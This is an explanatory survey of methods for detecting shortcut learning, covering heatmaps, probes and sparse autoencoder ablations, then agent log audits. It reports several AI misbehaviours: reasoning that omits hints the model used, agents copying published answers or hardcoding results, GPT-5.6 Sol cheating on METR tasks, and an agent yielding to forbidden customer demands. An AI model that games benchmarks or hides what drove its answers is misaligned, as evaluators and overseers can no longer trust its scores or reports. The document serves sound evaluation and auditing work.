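Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they don't already know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children who had not reached puberty had the tag.

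Without using the explanations, the researchers tested which models had learned the cue. They added the cue to pictures that each model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and put it in the picture, the heatmaps of models that relied on it marked it, but the heatmaps of normal models often did too. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect with any of the heatmap methods, even for someone who knew about the blurring.

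The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. The team warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median rating on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model using the cue, no warning | Model using the cue, warning |
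|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction responds to something the user has named in advance, such as stripes. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both these scores and a warning. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered unwarned participants' median confidence in the model from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a hospital from using a model.

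In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised how Adebayo and colleagues had scored heatmaps. When they checked that method, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap.

They instead trained a second model to classify explanations by whether they came from a model that relied on a cue. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then used 70 of each to train the second model and the other 30 of each to test it. On simple drawings of shapes, the second model was right 72% to 83% of the time from heatmaps and 80% to 89% from lists of influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps for pictures from the class that the cue had accompanied,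 it was right 84% to 90% of the time, even when the cue wasn't in the picture.

So the explanations do contain the information, but it is hard to use. The judge learned from 140 models that the researchers had built around a single cue, and an auditor would need to know the cue to build such models. The result is a reason to keep developing new methods, but it doesn't justify declaring a model sound after looking at a few heatmaps.

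Some newer methods analyse heatmaps statistically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to the model across a whole data set, and tests whether the ranking differs between models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) totals the importance of regions by the kind of object they contain, and reports that this can find a shortcut present in only a small share of pictures.

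Defenders of explanation methods can also point to their use in repairing models. Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting models that relied on a spurious cue, and found that those using explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small changes to pictures that flip the model's answer, then adds the changed pictures to the training data. Each changed picture is itself a small intervention, since it shows a change that affects the answer. An auditor still has to check what else changed, because a program that removes a chest drain from an X-ray may alter the lung as well.

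### Probes and the direction of a cue

Concept scores come from a network's activations, the numbers that represent an input at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from these activations, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about drains, but the network may not use it for the diagnosis.

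Many probes use a straight boundary to separate activations with the property from those without it, and the direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the property. To test whether the model depends on the property, an auditor can subtract each activation's component along that direction and let the network finish its calculation. For an activation *z* and a direction *w* of length 1, the result is *z* − (*z* · *w*)*w*. If *z* is (5, 2) and *w* is (0.8, 0.6), the component along *w* has size 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2. Subtracting 5.2*w* leaves (0.84, −1.12), which has no component along *w*, so a probe that uses only this direction can no longer detect the property.

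*BiasFlow* (2026) uses this test to compare the change in accuracy between cases where the cue is present or agrees with the target and all other cases. A fall in accuracy means that whatever was removed was helping the model's predictions, and a rise means it was hurting them. The paper calls this a sensitivity test and warns that it doesn't prove the direction represents only the cue.

That warning matters for chest drains, which usually accompany collapsed lungs. An auditor who compared all X-rays with drains to all those without would get a direction that partly represented collapsed lungs, and removing it would damage the diagnosis even in a model that ignored drains. Delzer and Bender advise finding the direction within a single class, for example by comparing collapsed lungs with and without drains. Even then, the network's representations of the cue and the disease may overlap, so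 that removing one removes some of the other.

### Removing features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what someone has decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders can help researchers list what a network represents before they decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation of the first as a sum of directions from a large set, leaving most of them unused for any one input. Researchers call these directions features, although they are internal to the network, unlike inputs such as age or income. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

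*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a removal test based on these features. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small language model as it processed short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers then examined the features that contributed to the classifier's answers. One responded to words about women, so they removed it by setting it to zero. They kept another that responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

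For the test, they used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removal | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. The first two columns also let us calculate accuracy for each group. Before the features were removed, the classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. Afterwards, the figures were about 93% and 85%. Removing the features therefore lowered accuracy slightly where gender had helped and raised it greatly where gender had been misleading, which is direct evidence that the original classifier depended on them. Removing randomly chosen features instead barely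 changed the scores, so general damage to the network does not explain the improvement.

*AbsTopK* (2025) expresses such a result as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

A classifier trained on balanced biographies got 93.0%, so the score here is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The test has also worked on larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran it on three language models, using a faster way to choose features. After removal, the classifiers' answers matched gender close to 50% of the time, and accuracy on the worst group was at least as high as with the best competing method that had no balanced training data. Results depend on the autoencoder, though. *Aligned Training* (2026) compared two training methods on Gemma 2 2B and found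 that which one separated the cue better depended on how many features could be active at once.

Unlike probes, this approach does not require anyone to label the gender of each person in the training data, and someone reading the list of features could, in principle, notice a cue they had never suspected. The biography experiment is a weak test of this advantage because everyone involved knew that gender was the cue. The reader also has to recognise which features should not matter. "RN" clearly concerns the job, but a feature for the names of certain hospitals would be harder to judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose features automatically, by measuring which ones drove answers that matched gender in a balanced set. This avoids personal judgement but requires labels again.

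The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layers of two image models, changing only the random seed. Li matched features that pointed in similar directions, removed each one separately, and compared the effects on the image model's output. The effects were nearly the same for only 12% to 70% of the matched pairs, depending on the layer and the number of features. The share was 0% for randomly shuffled pairs, so the matching does find some features with similar effects, but an auditor can't assume that a feature from one autoencoder has a reliable counterpart in another.

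Testing every feature that matters to a conclusion is safer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a useful check, which divides the change in the intended output by the average change in everything else. If removing a "gender" feature changes gender-related answers ten times as much as other answers, the label is probably right. If the ratio is near 1, the removal has only done general damage. A removal with no effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be in another feature or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

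### Written reasoning that leaves out the cue

Language models can explain their answers in words, but those explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They asked the models to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions and added cues to the prompts, either making A the correct option in every worked example or having the user suggest an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong option, accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models usually wrote a plausible argument for the wrong option, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

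Those models are now old, and later ones have been trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to two of these newer models. They asked each question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and code that revealed how the answer would be graded. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

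| Model | Share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint it had used |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% |

Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Newer models have replaced both of these and may behave differently. The percentages also depend on the hints, so they don't measure how often models in general leave out their reasons.

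The best reply is Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which distinguishes reasoning that only justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. A model can use a hint that the answer is "C" without any working, so the hint can influence the answer without appearing in the text. If a task is too hard to do without writing down intermediate steps, the model has to include them, and someone reading them has a much better chance of noticing a problem.

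This is a good argument for reading the reasoning behind a long and complicated plan. It applies less to shortcuts, which are mostly simple. A model can go straight to an answer from a tag in a corner or the word "nobody" in a sentence, much as it can from the hint. The reasoning is still worth reading for what it does mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning, for example, revealed that it remembered the "edit_only" parameter in SWE-bench Verified. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Plausible detail is also little evidence that an explanation is accurate, since Asadi and colleagues' text-only model wrote convincing explanations of X-rays it had never received.

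### Right answers from invalid proofs

Written reasoning can also contain visible errors and still end in the right answer. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues measured this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 29 models competition-style problems that required finding the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. The final answers are short and easy to mark, but reaching them properly takes a proof.

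The researchers marked the final answers, then used automated judges to check the steps. A common fault was trying a few convenient numbers and assuming the pattern held for all others. When a solution needed both a correct answer and valid steps, even leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, solved fewer than 10% of the problems. Scores were up to 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the final answers were marked.

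Trying a few numbers is a shortcut in the same sense as in the stars and moons example. It works on problems where the extreme case is simple, such as all variables being equal, and fails on the rest. A flawed proof doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. The model may have guessed the answer before trying to prove it, as mathematicians also do, or it may have found the answer soundly but written it up badly. An auditor can find out more by changing the problem so that the extreme case is no longer simple. A model that relied on convenient numbers should then get the answer wrong.

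### Measuring dependence without trusting the explanation

The hint study also provides a method that works when the written reasoning is missing or misleading. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model follows answers suggested by the user. She asks it 1,000 four-option questions, first without a suggestion and then suggesting a wrong option that the model didn't choose the first time.

With the suggestion, 200 answers change to the suggested option. Some would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. To estimate how many, she counts the changes to the two options that were neither suggested nor originally chosen. If there are 20, or 10 for each option, then about 10 of the 200 changes were probably due to chance and about 190 to the suggestion. If the reasoning mentions the suggestion in only 50 cases, reading it would have revealed roughly a quarter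 of the changes due to the suggestion.

She can do the same with a tag a heatmap has marked or a feature an autoencoder has found, as long as she also makes a comparable change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a random patch or removing a random feature. When an agent works over many steps, repeating the whole task this way can take a lot of compute, so the log of its actions is a more practical place to start.

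## Reading the full record of what an AI agent did

A benchmark for AI agents usually reports only whether the agent passed each task. An agent may search the web, open files, write programs and correct its own mistakes over hundreds of steps before it submits an answer. If the task is to research a question online, an agent that does the research gets the same mark as one that finds a public copy of the benchmark with the answers in it.

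A fail can be just as misleading. The agent may have lacked the ability, but the software it needed may also have been missing, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer. On one benchmark, overly strict marking of numerical answers underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

That example comes from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which argues that evaluators need to read the log, the full record of a run. Anyone who deploys an agent because of its benchmark score assumes that the score reflects its ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will use it safely. The score alone can't confirm any of these assumptions. For example, an agent that declines to answer and one that publishes a customer's credit card number both score zero.

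### What a log contains

A log has three parts. The inputs are everything the agent received before it started: the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions from the model's developer. The execution is the sequence of steps, including the model's written reasoning, each action and its result. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including the grader's instructions and decision.

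The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because they come from several places. The benchmark supplies the task, the model's developer may add hidden instructions, and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) adds more. Without these inputs, a reader can't tell whether an action broke the rules, since searching the web, for example, is the point of some tasks but defeats the purpose of others.

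Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for analysing logs:

1. **Decide what the analysis is for.** If the aim is to find rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. False alarms are easy to discard, so the search should miss as little as possible. Estimating how a behaviour affects scores requires few errors of either kind.
2. **Check that the logs contain what the question requires.** Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without its instructions, or relate cheating to success without the results.
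3. **Write a rubric and test it against human judgement.** The rubric lists the conditions a log has to meet to count as a case. People should check the resulting labels on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. **Relate the labels to the results.** If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score. Showing that a behaviour causes success or failure takes an experiment.

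### An airline benchmark with errors in both directions

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must look up bookings, make changes and follow the airline's written policy. The usual measure is pass^5, the probability that the agent succeeds at the same task five times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%.

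The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read logs of failed runs, together with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

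Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Exactly half of the tasks were faulty, so the average on those must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%, which means hardly any agent could pass them reliably.

The corrected figure depends partly on judgement. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two teams agreed on 41 of them. The method also searched only failed runs, so it could find only faults that make scores too low.

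Logs had already exposed a fault in the other direction on the same benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested the agent that the benchmark's own designers supply, which has worked examples in its prompt. The logs revealed that some of these examples were actual test tasks. This is train-test contamination, except that the test data leaked into the prompt instead of the training set. The researchers discovered it only after paying for the runs, and threw out the agent's results. (Kapoor and Narayanan, who traced the errors in the civil war papers, worked on both studies.)

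The logs also showed a difference between agents that an airline comparing only their scores would have missed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

### How often agents take shortcuts

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. Its logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 115,000 per run, so the researchers used language models to search them. They examined 1,634 logs from three benchmarks in detail.

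In eight runs on AssistantBench, which tests web research, the agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code instead of calculating them. The search that found these cases may have missed others. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which measures false alarms but not missed cases.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates on some benchmarks. They flag a run only if the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. They don't flag a run in which the agent opens a file of answers but doesn't use them. The one exception to the second condition is faulty grading, which can produce a misleading score without any action by the agent, as in one case where an empty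 submission received full marks.

They audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (passing runs only) | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 23 (21.7%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 14 (10.8%) |
| All others | 1,619 | 39 (2.4%) |

These figures don't give an overall rate of cheating, because the researchers chose the runs in different ways, and Frontier Science accounts for more than three quarters of the flagged runs. Its problems come from published papers, and agents often found the paper and copied the solution. Five groups of runs had no flags, and four of those came from internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't check these benchmarks, but agents are also less likely to find the answers to them.

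On Frontier Science, GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 runs (59%) and Kimi K2.6 passed 211 of 480 (44%). If the flagged runs count as failures, the scores fall to 21% and 13%. Each model's real ability probably lies between its two scores, since it might have solved some of the flagged problems without the paper.

Shao and colleagues report that removing access to the answers lowers the Frontier Science score by 0.447. This is exactly the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the remaining runs (0.403). The reported drop therefore seems to come from comparing runs that copied with runs that didn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard the problems were. Rerunning the same problems with the papers blocked would be a better test.

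### An audit that found nothing

Reading logs can also support a score. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 362 questions about large collections of workplace documents. The agent has to find figures in several files, reconcile their units and dates, and calculate a number. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, answered 59.4% and 54.7% of the questions correctly.

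The researchers read all 413 of these correct runs by hand. They looked for agents that had read the answer somewhere or reached it without the intended reasoning, and found none. They also scanned the commands in all 724 runs by the two models. In a few runs the agent had searched the whole system it was running on, but all of those runs ended in wrong answers.

Other evidence also suggests that the agents did not rely on shortcuts. The correct runs took a median of 12 actions for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the agents were not simply looking up the answers. All eight models in the study failed the same 56 questions, which would be surprising if a shortcut worked across the whole benchmark. This doesn't rule out shortcuts on individual questions, but the reading by hand covers those.

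The benchmark's design probably explains much of this result. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had used a partial-input test to remove questions that a model could answer without the documents. The audit covers only two models in one setup, and the benchmark's own designers did it. A different agent, or the same one with a web browser, would need a new audit.

### One model with three very different scores

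For some models, how evaluators treat cheating can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

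METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's result therefore depended on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated. R&D World gives all three estimates.

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
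| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

An example with invented numbers shows how one set of runs can produce such different results. Suppose an agent attempts ten 4-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, which are the longest in the test. It solves seven of the 4-hour tasks honestly. Of the 16-hour tasks, it solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

- If cheating counts as failure, the agent succeeds on 70% of the 4-hour tasks and 30% of the 16-hour ones. The 50% point lies halfway between them on a scale where each step doubles the length, so the time horizon is 8 hours.
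- If the four runs are left out, the agent succeeds on three of the remaining six 16-hour tasks. The time horizon is 16 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks at both lengths. The time horizon is somewhere above 16 hours, but the test has no longer tasks that could show where.

Dropping the runs discards the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. This is why the interval around the 71 hours is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Dropping runs can also bias the estimate upwards, because if an agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, most of the discarded runs would have failed without cheating.

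METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high if some cheating went undetected. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Someone who saw only one of these numbers couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

METR could examine the cheating closely because OpenAI had given it access to the model's unedited written reasoning. In return for sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post before publication. The post is still unflattering to the model, but an evaluator with independent access to the logs would not need the developer's approval.

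### A procedure for auditing logs

An auditor with too many logs to read can combine a language model's screening with checks by hand:

1. Define the violation in writing. One definition might be that the agent obtained the answer from a source the task did not intend and used it in its submission. The definition should list the sources that are allowed.
2. Have a language model screen every log, with the agent's instructions, the answer key and the grading in front of it. It should cite the exact step for each flag, and a program can reject any flag that cites a step that doesn't exist.
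3. Check a random sample of the flagged logs by hand, and another of the unflagged ones.
4. Use both samples to estimate how many violations there are in total, including those the screening missed.
5. Report the score with violations counted as successes, counted as failures and dropped.

Suppose the screening flags 100 of an agent's 1,000 runs. The auditor checks 50 of the flagged logs and confirms 30 violations, which suggests about 60 among all 100. She then checks 90 of the 900 unflagged logs and finds three more, which suggests that the screening missed about 30. The screening therefore caught about 60 of an estimated 90 violations, or two thirds.

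She checked half of the flagged logs but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, so each flagged violation she confirmed represents two and each missed one represents ten. The screening had flagged 30 of the 33 violations she confirmed by hand, but pooling the two samples to get a detection rate of 91% would overstate how many violations it catches.

If all 90 violations were in passing runs, the score is 50% if they count as successes, 41% if they count as failures and 45% if they are dropped. The estimate of 30 missed cases is rough because it depends on three logs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 85. A careful auditor would therefore check more of the unflagged logs before publishing a corrected score.

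Finding no violations is more reassuring when more logs have been checked. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many clean logs it takes to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. If 5% of runs contain a violation and the screening catches half of them, each run has a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged. The chance of seeing no correct flags in 120 runs is then 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%, so 120 clean logs are enough for the usual 95% confidence. If a person who catches 80% of violations reads the logs, 75 are enough. Assuming the same 80% detection rate, the 413 clean runs in the AGORA audit make a violation rate above 0.9% unlikely.

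### Would better benchmarks make logs unnecessary?

Many of these problems are faults in the benchmark. Designers can address them by keeping answers away from the agent, resetting the system between runs and testing the grader with empty submissions. AGORA suggests that careful design works.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can anticipate every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable and tasks get longer. A run on SWE-bench Verified supports this. Experts had screened the benchmark's problems, yet Mohl and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came across the official fix in the project's history and copied it, comments included. The AGORA team also needed the logs to confirm that their design had worked. Better benchmarks would reduce the number of violations in the logs, but someone would still have to check the logs.

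Others object that any success should count, and that finding an unexpected route is itself a skill. That can be true when the agent is doing real work, but a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, and a problem that nobody has solved yet won't have a published answer to find. In a few fields, the shortcut is close to the skill being tested. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to break into websites, Mohl and colleagues' screening models wrongly flagged nearly every run because looking for hidden information is part of the task.

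### Errors by automated readers

That mistake illustrates a more serious objection, that language models also make errors when they read logs. Mohl and colleagues measured these errors on 1,081 runs from widely used benchmarks. The table shows how well two models detected that an agent had access to the answer.

| Screening model | Violations caught | Clean runs left unflagged | Flags that were correct |
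|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Flagged by either | 75% | 80% | 37% |

The researchers checked flagged logs more often than unflagged ones, and these figures are corrected for that. Without the correction, GPT-5.4 would appear to have caught 84% of violations instead of 70%.

Even with both models, the screening missed a quarter of the violations, and most flags were wrong. Some errors came from misunderstanding the benchmark, as when GPT-5.4 treated an ordinary conversation with a simulated customer as a leak of information. The true performance may be worse than the table shows, because the people who checked the logs could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them. However, the researchers had not tried to get the best possible performance from the models.

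The judge used by Shao and colleagues did better on 53 hand-labelled runs from Frontier Science. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source, and 29 of its 31 flags were correct. But copying was so common in this sample that even random flags would mostly have been correct. The judge also flagged two of the 12 honest solutions. At that rate, about four in five flags would be wrong on a benchmark where only 5% of runs involve cheating. The rate must be lower elsewhere, because the judge flagged none of the 820 runs in the five clean groups. An auditor therefore has to measure the error rate again on each benchmark.

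Kirgis and colleagues accept that automated readers are imperfect, but argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. In their airline study, one model flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people judged faulty, and the other flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. That is too inaccurate for a final verdict, but it meant the researchers didn't have to find the faults unaided. They also argue that reading logs costs less than running more tasks, because the reader processes each log only a few times.

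### When the log doesn't explain the answer

A log records an agent's actions, but not always the reason for them. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that appeared nowhere in the task or in anything it had read during the run. It had probably memorised the key from public sources during training. Neither the screening models nor the human grader could decide whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. The model's written reasoning may not settle such questions, since models often leave out what influenced them.

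Some shortcuts also look like competent work. Shao and colleagues describe a program that looked like ordinary, efficient code. Only someone who knew how the benchmark measured speed could see that its score was meaningless. In another of their tests, the order of the variables in a data set revealed part of the answer. The agent's code was valid and produced the right kind of output, so nothing in the log looked like cheating.

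The researchers confirmed that shortcut by comparing scores with and without it. The method scored 0.639 when it used the order of the variables and 0.018 when it didn't. An auditor can check any suspicious run the same way, by closing the shortcut and having the agent try the task again. This is expensive for long tasks, but the auditor can use the log to choose which runs are worth repeating. Repeating the flagged tasks with the loopholes closed would show how many GPT-5.6 Sol could solve honestly, which none of the three scoring rules can show.
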